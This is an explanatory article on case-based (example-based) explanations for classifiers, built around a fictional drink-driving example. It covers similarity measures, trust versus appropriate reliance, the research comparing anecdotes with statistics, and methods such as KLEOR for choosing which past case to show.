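# Case-based explanations for classifiers and their effect on user trust

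## How a past case is used to justify a prediction

A case-based explanation supports a computer's prediction by showing the user a similar past case and its outcome. The prediction comes from a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. Lawyers similarly argue from precedent, and doctors from earlier patients. Case-based explanations are called example-based in many studies and precedent-based in a few. Their supporters expect a real past case to persuade people more than a general rule does. Persuading people is easily confused with helping them make better decisions, which is a separate matter.

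Much of the research uses the problem of predicting whether someone who has been drinking is over the legal driving limit. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, worked with records of 127 people drinking in Dublin one evening in February 2005. Each record gives the person's weight and gender, how long they had been drinking, how many units of alcohol they had drunk and what they had last eaten, along with a breathalyser reading. A reading of 36 or more was over the limit.

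Suppose that a system with such records to draw on predicts that Mark, a man of medium build who has drunk 10 units over three hours after a snack, is over the limit. (Mark is fictional, and so are all the drinkers and figures in his example.) The system could show him its prediction in three ways:

- As a bare output, with no explanation: "Over the limit."
- With a rule-based explanation, an if-then statement that fits him: "Over the limit. If a man has drunk more than 7 units and eaten no more than a snack, he is over the limit."
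- With a case-based explanation: "Over the limit. Tom, a man of your build, drank 8 units over two hours after a snack. His reading was 39."

Mark can only accept or reject a prediction given without an explanation. The rule gives him something to examine, but he has to believe that it holds, and Nugent and Cunningham (2005) observe in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* that a rule's validity is not always easy to judge. Tom's blood-alcohol reading is a measurement, so Mark has little reason to dispute it, but he can dispute whether he and Tom are alike in the ways that matter. People do seem to like being shown a past case. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003) found that past drinkers' cases scored significantly better than rules as explanations of blood-alcohol predictions.

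### Where the past case comes from

The technique behind Tom's appearance is case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by finding a similar solved one and reusing its solution. CBR grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory at Yale. Janet Kolodner built the first CBR system there in the early 1980s, a program that answered questions about a former US Secretary of State's travels and meetings. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gives the example of a physician whose patient reminds them of someone they treated two weeks earlier. If the two patients share important symptoms, and not just hair colour, the physician can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

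A case is a stored record of such an episode. Watson and Marir, in *Case-Based Reasoning*, divide a case into the problem, the solution and the outcome, though many cases have only two of these. Tom's case pairs a description of his evening with his breathalyser result. The stored cases make up the case base, and the new situation, here Mark's, is the query.

Aamodt and Plaza describe the reasoning as a cycle of four steps, which run as follows for Mark.

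1. Retrieve: the system searches the case base for the drinker most like Mark and finds Tom.
2. Reuse: it takes Tom's class, over the limit, as its prediction for Mark.
3. Revise: someone breathalyses Mark and corrects the prediction if it was wrong.
4. Retain: Mark's evening and his reading go into the case base, where they may one day help to classify somebody else.

Classification uses a simplified version of this cycle. In a fuller system, the reuse step adapts the old solution to the new circumstances. A classifier copies the class unchanged, which Watson and Marir call "null adaptation" and consider suitable where the reasoning is complex but the answer is simple, as with a bank loan decision. Aamodt and Plaza would not call a list of feature values with a class attached a typical case, because they expect a case to have more information and more internal structure. The cycle also does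 not often run automatically. When Watson and Marir reviewed the commercial tools in the mid-1990s, many mainly retrieved and reused cases and left revision to the people who managed the case base.

For explanation, then, nearly everything hangs on retrieval. The case that the system retrieves is the case that it has to show.

### Measuring similarity

To retrieve the most similar case a system needs a number for similarity. Cummins and Bridge give the standard formula, a weighted average over the features. For a stored case $X$ and a query $Q$,

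$$\mathrm{Sim}(X,Q)=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{sim}_a(X,Q)}{\sum_a w_a}$$

where $a$ runs over the features, $w_a$ is the weight of a feature and $\mathrm{sim}_a$ is the similarity on that feature alone. A categorical feature such as gender scores 1 if the two values match and 0 if they differ. A numeric feature scores

$$\mathrm{sim}_a(X,Q)=1-\frac{|X_a-Q_a|}{\mathrm{range}_a}$$

where the range is the gap between the largest and smallest values that the feature can take. Two identical drinkers have a similarity of 1. The stored case with the highest score is the query's nearest neighbour.

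Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, used a blood-alcohol case base of 85 people leaving a pub, with five features: gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal and duration. They treated all five as categories and weighted them equally. The example below keeps their features and equal weights but treats amount and duration as numbers, so that it uses both halves of the formula. Amounts run from 4 to 14 units (a range of 10) and durations from one to five hours (a range of 4). The score on each feature is in brackets.

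| | Mark (query) | Tom | Liam | Aoife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | man | man (1) | man (1) | woman (0) |
| Frame size | medium | medium (1) | medium (1) | medium (1) |
| Amount | 10 units | 8 units (0.80) | 10 units (1) | 6 units (0.60) |
| Meal | snack | snack (1) | lunch (0) | snack (1) |
| Duration | 3 hours | 2 hours (0.75) | 3 hours (1) | 2 hours (0.75) |
| Similarity to Mark | | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
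| Reading | unknown | 39, over | 34, under | 46, over |

Tom's score is (1 + 1 + 0.80 + 1 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.91. He is the nearest neighbour, so the system predicts that Mark is over the limit and shows Tom's case as the explanation.

Liam matches Mark on everything except the meal, and the formula counts his lunch as a total mismatch with Mark's snack. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, consider this too crude for a feature whose values have a natural order. They rank meals as none, snack, lunch and full, and score two meals by how far apart they are in the ranking, so neighbours have a similarity of 2/3. This raises Liam's similarity to Mark to 0.93, above Tom's. Because Liam was under the limit, the prediction for Mark flips and its explanation changes too, even though the data are the same.

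The weights can do the same. If the amount drunk counts five times as much as any other feature, then even with the crude meal score Liam reaches 0.89 and Tom drops to 0.86. Watson and Marir call the choice of weights the biggest problem with nearest-neighbour retrieval, and someone who sees only the retrieved case can't tell how the designers chose them.

Many systems make the prediction more stable by letting several neighbours vote, with each vote weighted by similarity. With the refined meal score, the three drinkers' votes total 0.91 + 0.67 = 1.58 for "over" and 0.93 for "under", so the system again predicts that Mark is over the limit. But his nearest neighbour is now Liam, who was under it. To support its prediction with a past case, the system has to skip Liam and show Tom, the nearest case in the predicted class. Even Tom may not be the most persuasive choice, since researchers have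 devised several methods for picking a better case than the nearest.

### Justification and transparency

Cummins and Bridge distinguish justification, which means supporting an answer to convince the user that it is correct, from transparency, which means showing how the system found it. Showing Tom without mentioning Liam is defensible as justification, but much less so as transparency. The other goals Cummins and Bridge list are defending the system's strategy, clarifying its terms and teaching the user about the subject. Their own work is about justification, and they say explicitly that they want to raise the user's confidence in the system and its conclusions.

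In one example from the literature, a friend in a bar tells you that you are too drunk to drive, and justifies this by comparing you with someone in the news who was recently prosecuted for drink driving. The comparison could be a good justification, but it reveals very little about how she reached her view, which might rest entirely on the way you just walked back from the bar.

When a classifier consults a single neighbour, the two aims almost coincide, because Tom's record both supports the answer and is its source. Once several cases vote, a single case can still support the answer, but it no longer fully shows where the answer came from. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, point out that a CBR system could in principle explain any step of its cycle, including why it retrieved this case, how it adapted the solution, and how earlier decisions about what to retain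 left it with these cases to choose from. Showing Tom's record beside Mark's explains none of these steps. Nugent and Cunningham add that a similarity measure can contain a lot of knowledge about the subject, which a simple case-based explanation assumes the user already has. A novice without that knowledge may not see why the case is relevant.

The gap is widest with a black-box model, such as a neural network, whose inner workings users cannot follow. A neural network does not look up a stored drinker when it makes a prediction. Someone can still search the records afterwards for a drinker like Tom and show him to Mark, who may be just as convinced. But Mark's being convinced is not evidence of the explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what produced the prediction.

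"Justification" also has a more demanding sense. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that establishing whether a system's use is legitimate takes reasons that connect its behaviour to goals and principles, not just an account of how it behaves. Mark might accept that he is over the limit and still object to a machine deciding whether he gets his car keys back, and Tom's reading does not answer that objection. Research on case-based explanation mostly uses the narrower sense, in which justifying a prediction means giving grounds for thinking it correct.

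### Being convinced and deciding well

To test whether a past case works as a justification, researchers have measured several things, including convincingness and trust. Convincingness is how far users say an explanation persuades them that the prediction is right. Trust is the broader attitude that one can depend on the system. Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. Gates and colleagues, for instance, asked participants "Is the provided explanation convincing?" and then whether they would expect to trust the system's future decisions, with answers on a five-point scale.

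Reliance is what the user does with a prediction, and researchers measure it by how often people follow predictions. It doesn't always match trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that one person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, while another may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Overreliance is following a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, which requires the user to tell them apart.

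A hypothetical experiment illustrates how trust can go up while decisions get worse. Users see 100 predictions of whether a drinker is over the limit, 70 of them right and 30 wrong, and make their own decision each time. One group sees only the predictions, and the other also sees a past case with each one.

| | Bare output | With a past case |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (out of 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
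| Right predictions followed (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 30) | 9 | 24 |
| All predictions followed (of 100) | 65 | 87 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 77 | 69 |

Showing users past cases raised their trust ratings and made them follow the system more often. These users made seven more correct decisions when the system's prediction was right, but fifteen more mistakes when it was wrong. They were slightly less accurate than the system alone, while the group without explanations was more accurate than the system.

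This could easily happen with real past cases, because Tom's reading of 39 is real whether or not Mark is over the limit. If the system is wrong about Mark, it can still cite Tom's case, so Mark needs another way to notice that the comparison fails.

How much harm this does depends on how good the system is. If a share $p$ of its predictions is right, and an explanation raises the rate at which people follow right predictions by $r$ and wrong ones by $s$, then accuracy changes by

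$$p\,r-(1-p)\,s$$

In the table, $p$ is 0.7, $r$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.5, so users' accuracy falls by 8 percentage points. The same change in behaviour would raise it by 4 points if the system were right 90% of the time. A rise in users' accuracy therefore does not prove that an explanation has made them more discerning. With a very accurate system, people can do well by accepting every prediction, which Raees and Papangelis do not consider appropriate reliance.

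Counting how often people follow right and wrong predictions doesn't show whether the advice changed their answers, since a person who agrees with a correct prediction may have thought so already. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review have people decide once on their own and again after seeing the system's advice. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong at first switched to a correct prediction, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the prediction was wrong.

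## Theoretical reasons why a case might convince more than a rule

The idea that a past case persuades people better than a rule is older than any experiment on it. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, gave the usual argument and credited part of it to earlier work by Riesbeck. A system is useless if people won't accept its results, and they may first want to know that it reached those results in a reasonable way. Leake thought that neural networks could offer no explanation at all, though researchers have since devised many ways of explaining them. A rule-based system can cite its rules, but users may not accept them or fully understand them. A CBR system can instead show users a real event.

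People can understand a rule without accepting it. Mark can understand the rule about 7 units and a snack but still reject it because he thinks he holds his drink better than most men. Tom's case is easy to understand because it is short and concrete, but it is more likely than the rule to convince Mark only if he is less inclined to argue with an event than with a generalisation.

Leake also thought cases could be better evidence than rules, not just more persuasive. When nobody understands a subject well, its rules will be imperfect, while a case records what happened. Doctors' anecdotes, for instance, can contain knowledge that nobody has yet codified. Users can also inspect a case to judge whether it applies, and compare the two most similar cases if they disagree. A neural network merges conflicting evidence into one answer, so users can't see the conflict. Keeping cases makes it possible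 to show the conflict, but users benefit only if they see both sides. A system that shows Mark only Tom's case, and not Liam's, hides the conflict as a neural network does.

Leake's evidence came from studies of how people think, not from experiments on explanations. Car mechanics, physicians, students learning to program and people deciding under time pressure all drew on earlier examples, mostly from their own experience. A case-based explanation, however, may show users a case they have never encountered.

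### Three claimed advantages

Nugent and Cunningham, quoting Leake's argument, claim that past cases have three advantages over rules: they are real evidence, their form is fixed and simple, and people naturally reason by analogy.

Some proponents of case-based explanation call its use of real evidence its great strength, and expect it to work best on users who are unfamiliar with a black-box system or suspicious of it. Tom's reading is real, but applying it to Mark assumes that men who match on these features fall on the same side of the limit. That assumption is a generalisation, and it may be no safer than the rule. A rule-based explanation states its generalisation, so Mark can object to it, whereas a case-based explanation leaves it implicit in the similarity measure. A case may therefore convince people partly because they can't see the doubtful assumption.

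A true case can also be irrelevant. Aoife's reading of 46 is as genuine as Tom's, but she is a woman who drank four units less than Mark, so her reading is weak evidence about his. Even a good match can mislead. Nugent and Cunningham discuss a point made by McSherry, another CBR researcher, that some of the features a case shares with the query may be evidence against the prediction. Mark and Tom both ate a snack, which adds a full point to the sum behind their similarity score, but eating is, if anything, a reason to expect a lower reading. Someone who counts every match as support for "over the limit" will wrongly count the snack as support too.

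The claim that cases have a simple form addresses a problem with rules. To explain a complicated model, researchers often train a simpler one, such as a set of rules or a decision tree, to imitate it, but the imitation is inexact. Nugent and Cunningham cite a 1998 study by Domingos, who combined many models into a more accurate one and then built a model to explain it. The explanatory model kept only 60% of the improvement in accuracy. A closer imitation needs more rules and eventually becomes too long to follow. A case stays short however complicated the model is. Tom's record, for example, has five features and a reading.

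Past cases avoid the trade-off between accuracy and readability mainly by leaving out the complicated part. The record of a past case doesn't show how complicated the model is, or which feature weights made that case the nearest neighbour. A reader given a half-page rule can at least see that the matter is complicated.

Nugent and Cunningham are more cautious about the third advantage, saying that analogy is a natural form of explanation "in some domains". Psychologists have studied where people naturally use analogy and whether it persuades.

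### How people categorise

Exemplar theory in psychology holds that people sort things much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does, by storing the individual examples they meet and accepting a new item into a category if it is similar enough to those. *Categorization*, a review of research on animals, compares a monkey's memory of eagles under this theory to a carousel of slides, one for each eagle it has seen. The rival prototype theory holds that the monkey averages these eagles into one typical eagle. Rule-based theories hold that people check for a few defining features instead.

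If exemplar theory is right, people judge new things by comparing them with remembered examples, so a past case should be easy for them to use. If people mainly use rules, they have to work out the rule behind the case themselves, and a rule-based explanation would save them the trouble. The evidence supports both accounts. According to *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex*, people who estimate a quantity from several clues draw on both abstract rules about the clues and memories of similar examples.

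Whether a rule or a case explains better depends on the kind of category. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* contrasts categories that a short rule can capture, such as round objects, with categories whose members are mostly small, mostly round and mostly shiny, where no single feature decides membership. A rule is probably the better explanation for the first kind, and examples for the second. Drink-driving falls between the two. The amount drunk matters a great deal, but build, food and time all shift the threshold, and a rule that allowed for all of them would be long.

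Resemblance to known examples influences people even when they have a perfect rule. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, describe experiments in which Hahn and other colleagues told participants exactly which three features put a drawn object in category A. The participants then saw 12 examples, three times each, before classifying 96 new objects. Half of the new objects resembled the examples in ways that were irrelevant to the category. Participants made mistakes on only 5 to 9% of objects, so they were clearly using the rule. But they recognised objects in the category faster when those objects also looked like the examples. Feedback after each answer did not remove the effect. Brumby and Hahn tried to reproduce this with a computer model that chose between the rule and the remembered examples according to how well each had worked. Given feedback, the model learned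 to avoid the examples, unlike the human participants.

This suggests that an irrelevant likeness between Mark and Tom could make the comparison feel more apt than it is. But it does little to show that cases have more influence than rules, because the likeness affected how quickly people answered, while the rule largely determined what they answered. An explanation also differs from learning as both theories describe it, because the user sees only one example, chosen by someone else's similarity measure.

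### Anecdotes and statistics

Research on persuasion has compared individual examples with generalisations more directly, by testing anecdotes against statistics. A rule resembles a statistic in that it sums up many cases, but it does not give their number or the share that it fits. Still, if people find particular events more convincing than general statements, anecdotes should persuade them more than statistics do.

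Hoeken (2001), in *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, cites Baesler and Burgoon's count of 19 experiments comparing anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more convincing in 13 and statistics in two, with no difference in the other four. But the anecdotes were usually more vivid, and when Baesler and Burgoon made the two kinds of evidence equally vivid, statistics were more convincing.

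Hoeken then had 324 people read a newspaper article about a plan to build a cultural centre in the Dutch town of Doetinchem. In the article, the mayor claimed that the centre would make a profit within four years. One version supported this with the example of a successful centre in Groningen, another with the average result of 27 centres, and a third with causes, such as a popular cinema nearby having burnt down. Readers found all three equally vivid. Those who read the statistics were the most inclined to believe the claim. The anecdote and the causes were equally persuasive, although readers rated the anecdote as the weaker argument. People's opinion of an argument is evidently not a reliable measure of how much it persuaded them, which is a problem for studies that ask users whether an explanation is convincing.

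Hoeken deliberately chose an anecdote that was a poor match. Groningen is much larger than Doetinchem, has a university and lies in another part of the country, so the anecdote resembles Aoife's case more than Tom's. The result shows that a badly matched case persuades poorly, but a well-matched one might do better.

Across many studies, neither statistical nor narrative evidence is dependably more persuasive. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, including one of 16 comparisons between the two. Statistics were more persuasive by an average correlation of 0.044, which is indistinguishable from zero. The plausible range for a new study ran from −0.307 to 0.385, so either kind could have a clear advantage. This conflicts with any simple reading of exemplar theory that predicts cases will generally persuade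 better. The amount of evidence had a more dependable effect, with an average correlation of 0.225 and a plausible range entirely above zero. If that carries over to classifiers, showing Mark three similar drinkers instead of one may matter more than choosing between a case and a rule.

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, found a pattern in the mixed results of 61 papers. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the issue affected their health or themselves, and less persuasive when they were not. Mark, with his car keys in his hand, should be highly engaged. A volunteer judging a stranger's evening on a screen probably isn't, so laboratory studies could underestimate how much Tom's case would sway Mark. This is only a tendency, and O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying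 the circumstances rarely made a message's advantage predictable.

The effect may also depend on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while narratives had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) also found that narratives strengthened people's intention to act. Tom's case might then persuade Mark to leave the car behind without much changing how drunk he thinks he is. But Tom's record consists of five features and a breathalyser reading, which is hardly a narrative. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* distinguishes stories, which have characters and goals, from testimonials, which work more like examples, and the record falls short even of a testimonial.

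In perhaps the most relevant experiments, people see a single case alongside the general evidence. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, told participants about a fictitious trial in which vitamin B-12 injections had worked for 87.3% of 1,000 patients with chronic headaches. Some participants also read about one patient in the trial whose headaches had persisted. She was already counted in the 12.7% of failures, so her story added no information, but those who read it thought the treatment less effective. Neither adding a success story nor showing a diagram of 100 patients with her circled reliably reversed this effect, although the diagram did raise people's opinion of the treatment overall.

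A success story without any figures convinced people about as much as the results of the whole trial. (The patient in the story had also taken part in a trial, so readers may have assumed that others had done well too.) Adding the story to the figures made no difference. For Mark, this suggests that Tom's case could be persuasive if he knows nothing else, but that Liam's could dissuade him more than Tom's persuades him. Gates and colleagues did find that ratings fell when they showed users the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar case with the opposite outcome, beside the nearest neighbour. A designer who wants to convince users therefore has a motive to leave out the comparison that Leake thought users should make.

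### Dodge's case against past cases

Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that designers should generally avoid case-based explanations because people seem to dislike them, the link between case and prediction is weak, they offer too little evidence for the claim, and they are restrictive.

The evidence that people dislike case-based explanations comes mainly from experiments in which participants rated the fairness of decisions about matters such as loans and reoffending. But a defendant may believe that people like her tend to reoffend and still think it unfair to be judged by what they did. Participants in the study by Cunningham and colleagues found past cases more convincing than rules. Those in the study by Gates and colleagues did not rate any of four ways of presenting cases negatively, though that study did not compare cases with rules or unexplained outputs. Dodge acknowledges that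 there is little evidence, citing a survey by Keane and Kenny of 1,102 papers on explaining by example, fewer than five of which had adequately tested the idea on users.

Dodge's objection about the weak link is more serious. Case-based explanation relies on distance, but the same distance can matter more for some cases than for others. A difference of one unit is trivial between two people who have barely drunk anything, but near the limit it can change the class. Missing features can also change which cases are nearest. A chess board contains everything relevant, so similar positions probably call for similar moves, but records of people always leave something out. If nobody in the pub had asked about food, Liam would match Mark on all four remaining features, with a similarity of 1, and Tom would drop to 0.89.

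Nugent and Cunningham partly address this by telling users which features matter most near the query and how the differences affect the prediction. In one of their examples, the system predicts a reading of 26 for a man who drank 9.9 units over 200 minutes, and shows him a man who drank 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a reading of 21. It adds that the longer time and the smaller amount both lower the second man's reading. This helps only with recorded features. Dodge accepts that missing features probably weaken every kind of explanation, but expects them to weaken case-based ones most. A rule about units and snacks also ignores Mark's medication, but Mark knows what he is taking, whereas he can't find out whether Tom was taking anything.

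Dodge also calls case-based explanation "epistemically outmatched", meaning that it offers weak evidence for a strong claim. One example doesn't prove what will happen in the next case, and sometimes the evidence contradicts the claim. Dodge and colleagues had earlier generated explanations that reported how many people with the same features as the defendant had reoffended. For 16% of their test data, fewer than half of those people had the outcome that the system predicted.

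However, proof is too high a standard for a case-based explanation, since rules learned from data also have exceptions. An explanation that contradicts the prediction can also be very useful. If only four in ten people identical to a defendant reoffended, the person deciding about her has good reason to doubt a prediction that she will. Leake wanted users to see this kind of conflict, but they can see it only if the system reports how many similar cases had each outcome. If it always shows a single case from the predicted class, users will never see a conflict, however weak the evidence for the prediction is.

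Dodge conjectures that past cases are a bad idea unless the classifier itself works by nearest neighbours or something similar. Dodge would prefer explanations that reveal something about the decision boundary, such as telling Mark that he would have been under the limit with 6 units. That statement is more informative about the classifier than Tom's case is, but it describes only the classifier, and would be just as accurate if the classifier were wrong about drinkers like Mark. Tom's reading is a measurement of what happened to someone, so it is some evidence about Mark even if the classifier is poor.

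Finally, designers can use past cases only if they still have the training data and are free to show it to users. That is difficult when a model has learned from huge amounts of text, or when the records are private. Removing Tom's name may not be enough, since anyone who was drinking with him could recognise him from his build, his snack and his 8 units. These limits don't affect how convincing a case is when designers can use one, and they could collect cases from people who agree to share them. But blurring Tom's details to protect him removes what Mark needs for the comparison.

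### Predictions to test

The theories differ over what makes a case persuasive. If people are impressed simply because a case is real, Aoife's case should convince them about as well as Tom's. If they care about relevance, a case should be less convincing the less similar it is to the query. Exemplar theory suggests that cases should have their greatest advantage over rules where no short rule exists, and little or none where a simple rule works. Hoeken's results are a reason to measure whether people accept the prediction, as well as how they rate the explanation.

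A rule should help people understand the system better than a case does, at least at first, because a rule covers a whole group of drinkers, while Tom's case shows the system's answer for only one. An experimenter could test this by taking the explanations away and asking people to guess what the system will predict for new drinkers. If people learn from examples as exemplar theory holds, those who see cases should catch up as they see more cases.

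The effect on decision quality depends on whether people check the match. If they do, as Leake hoped, a poor match should alert them to some of the wrong predictions, and they should follow fewer of these. If a genuine reading convinces them regardless of the match, they should follow both right and wrong predictions more often. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish these effects, because an equal rise in both rates also improves it whenever the system is right more than half the time, so experimenters have to measure separately how often people follow right and wrong predictions.

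## Choosing which past case to show

Of the drinkers over the limit in the first example, Tom is the most like Mark, but Mark could still object to the comparison. Tom drank his 8 units in two hours, while Mark drank his 10 over three, so Mark's body had longer to clear the alcohol. Mark would find it harder to object to a comparison with a man of his own build who ate the same snack, drank for the same three hours, had only 9 units and was still over the limit.

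Such a case supports an a fortiori argument, in which a conclusion that holds where there is less reason for it should also hold where there is more. Cummins and Bridge point out that the case can differ from the query in various features, as long as the difference makes the conclusion less likely for the case than for the query. To persuade someone that they are over the alcohol limit, a system would look for a similar person who was heavier or had drunk less and was still over. To persuade someone that they are under it, the system would look for a similar person who was lighter, had eaten less or had drunk more and was still under. Researchers call these cases more marginal because they lie between the query and the decision boundary in feature space.

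A similarity score doesn't show whether a past case is above or below the query. A man who drank 10.5 units is closer to Mark than a man who drank 9, but Mark can reply that the first man drank more than he did. A nearest neighbour that isn't identical to the query makes a good a fortiori case only by luck.

Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, connect marginal cases with what psychologists call semi-factuals, such as "even if you had drunk only 9 units, you would still be over the limit". In one of the experiments they describe, by McCloy and Byrne, a man has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People who considered that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split saw his choice of dessert as less of a cause. Semi-factuals also discourage people from questioning an outcome. That suits a designer who wants to convince Mark, but a semi-factual could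 also leave him thinking that the amount he drank hardly matters.

### Scoring cases with hand-coded utilities

In *Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (2004), Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues separated the search for an explanation from the search for a prediction. The invented records below illustrate their method. All the drinkers are men who had a snack.

| | Body weight | Amount | Duration | Result |
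|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark (query) | 80 kg | 10 units | 3 hours | unknown |
| Dan | 80 kg | 10.5 units | 3 hours | over |
| Ben | 80 kg | 9 units | 3 hours | over |
| Cal | 75 kg | 8 units | 3.5 hours | over |
| Rory | 85 kg | 6 units | 4.5 hours | over |
| Sean | 85 kg | 7 units | 4 hours | under |

1. The system predicts Mark's class in the usual way. His three nearest neighbours are Dan, Ben and Cal, who were all over the limit, so it predicts that he is over too.
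2. It collects similar cases as candidates and rules out those in the other class, which removes Sean.
3. It scores each candidate's features with utility functions that an expert has written for the predicted class.
4. It averages each candidate's scores and shows the case with the highest average.

For a candidate $X$, a query $Q$ and a predicted class $c$, the average is

$$\mathrm{Exp}(X,Q,c)=\frac{\sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{exp}_a(X,Q,c)}{\sum_a w_a}$$

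This has the same form as the similarity formula, but similarity falls equally fast in both directions, while the utility $\mathrm{exp}_a$ falls faster in one. Suppose the utility is 1 for an exact match. If the prediction is "over", it might fall by 0.05 for each step towards the boundary (5 kg heavier than Mark, 1 unit less or half an hour longer) and by 0.4 for each step away from it. With equal feature weights, Ben scores 0.98, Dan 0.93, Rory 0.87 and Cal 0.82. Dan is the nearest neighbour, but he scores lower than Ben because he differs from Mark by half a unit in the direction away from the boundary.

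By a fortiori logic alone, Rory would be the best case to show, since he was heavier than Mark, drank far less over a longer evening and was still over the limit. Doyle and colleagues did not favour such extreme cases because cases close to the boundary are more likely to be outliers, and people may find them less convincing. How quickly a case's utility should fall as the differences grow is a matter of judgement. For children with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, experts wanted utility to fall more sharply with differences in age than it does with differences in units of alcohol in the drink-driving example.

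The method therefore needs a lot of expert time. With $m$ features and $n$ classes, it can require $m \times n$ utility functions, which is ten for the drink-driving data, with its five features and two classes. An expert preferred the method's choice to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. However, Aryal and Keane report that researchers in a later study had to redefine the utilities halfway through to match users' assessments. Experts are likely to find the system's choices convincing if they have to tell it beforehand what convinces them.

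### Using the nearest unlike neighbour as a guide

Cummins and Bridge designed KLEOR (Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval) to find marginal cases using only the similarity measure that the classifier already has. It starts from the query's nearest unlike neighbour. For Mark this is Sean, the only man under the limit. The decision boundary must run somewhere between them, so a case on the way from Mark to Sean, but still over the limit, should be a good explanation. KLEOR has three variants:

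- Sim-Miss picks the case in the predicted class that is most similar to the nearest unlike neighbour.
- Global-Sim does the same, but considers only cases that are more similar to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is.
- Attr-Sim counts the features on which each case in the predicted class is closer to the query than the nearest unlike neighbour is. It picks the case with the highest count and breaks ties by similarity to the nearest unlike neighbour.

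The table applies them to Mark, with ranges of 50 kg, 10 units and 5 hours. Sean's similarity to Mark is 0.80.

| | Similarity to Mark | Similarity to Sean | Features closer to Mark than Sean's | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.98 | 0.78 | 3 | none |
| Ben | 0.97 | 0.83 | 3 | Attr-Sim |
| Cal | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2 | Global-Sim |
| Rory | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0 | Sim-Miss |

Sim-Miss picks Rory because he is the most like Sean. But Rory is on the far side of Sean from Mark, and Rory's result is odd because Sean weighed the same, drank more in less time and was still under the limit. Sim-Miss works best when the boundary divides the cases neatly in two, which it doesn't here. Global-Sim rules Rory out because he is less like Mark than Sean is. It picks Cal, whose amount and duration both lie between Mark's and Sean's, but Mark can attribute Cal's reading to Cal's lower weight. Only Attr-Sim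 finds Ben, whose case gives Mark no reason to object.

Even Attr-Sim does not ensure that a numeric feature's value lies between the other two. Cummins and Bridge treat its test as equivalent to checking this, but it checks only closeness. Dan drank half a unit more than Mark, so his amount is not between Mark's and Sean's, but he passes because Sean's amount differs from Mark's by three units. Dan ties with Ben and loses only on the tie-break. Without Ben's case, the system would have shown Mark the case of a man who drank more than he did.

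Voting causes another problem. Suppose a sixth man matched Mark except that he drank 10.2 units, and was under the limit. Dan and Ben would outvote him, so the prediction would stand, but he would replace Sean as the nearest unlike neighbour. The over-limit drinker most like him is Dan, so Sim-Miss would search in the wrong direction. Cummins and Bridge avoid this by finding the query's nearest neighbour in the predicted class and ignoring any unlike case that is at least as close to that neighbour as the query is. KLEOR would then skip the sixth man and use Sean again.

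To find out how often each method works, Cummins and Bridge randomly divided their 127 drinkers into 85 stored cases and 42 queries. They did this 100 times, for a total of 4,200 queries. They predicted each query's class by a vote of its three nearest neighbours. If a method found no suitable case, it used the nearest neighbour in the predicted class instead.

| Method | Queries on which it fell back |
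|---|---|
| Explanation-oriented retrieval | 5% |
| Sim-Miss | 20% |
| Attr-Sim | 24% |
| Global-Sim | 41% |

Explanation-oriented retrieval rarely falls back, because it accepts any case in the right class. Attr-Sim falls back less often than Global-Sim, although it looks stricter, because a case qualifies if it passes on a single feature. Cummins and Bridge suggest requiring a minimum number of features, which would make Attr-Sim fall back more often but improve the cases it finds. A low fallback figure in the table is therefore not a sign of good explanations.

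The three KLEOR variants all chose the same case for 43% of queries. Explanation-oriented retrieval agreed with any one of them on only 4 to 6% of queries, so two methods with the same aim can choose very different cases. When the choices differed, most of the 30 staff and students who compared them preferred KLEOR's. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge that the utilities they hand-coded for explanation-oriented retrieval may have been wrong.

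KLEOR is also vulnerable to bad data. Records with errors tend to lie at the edges of their class, and each variant favours the candidate nearest the edge. Rory's record, for example, could come from a faulty breathalyser. One remedy is to choose the qualifying case closest to the query instead of the one closest to the nearest unlike neighbour, though this makes the argument less striking.

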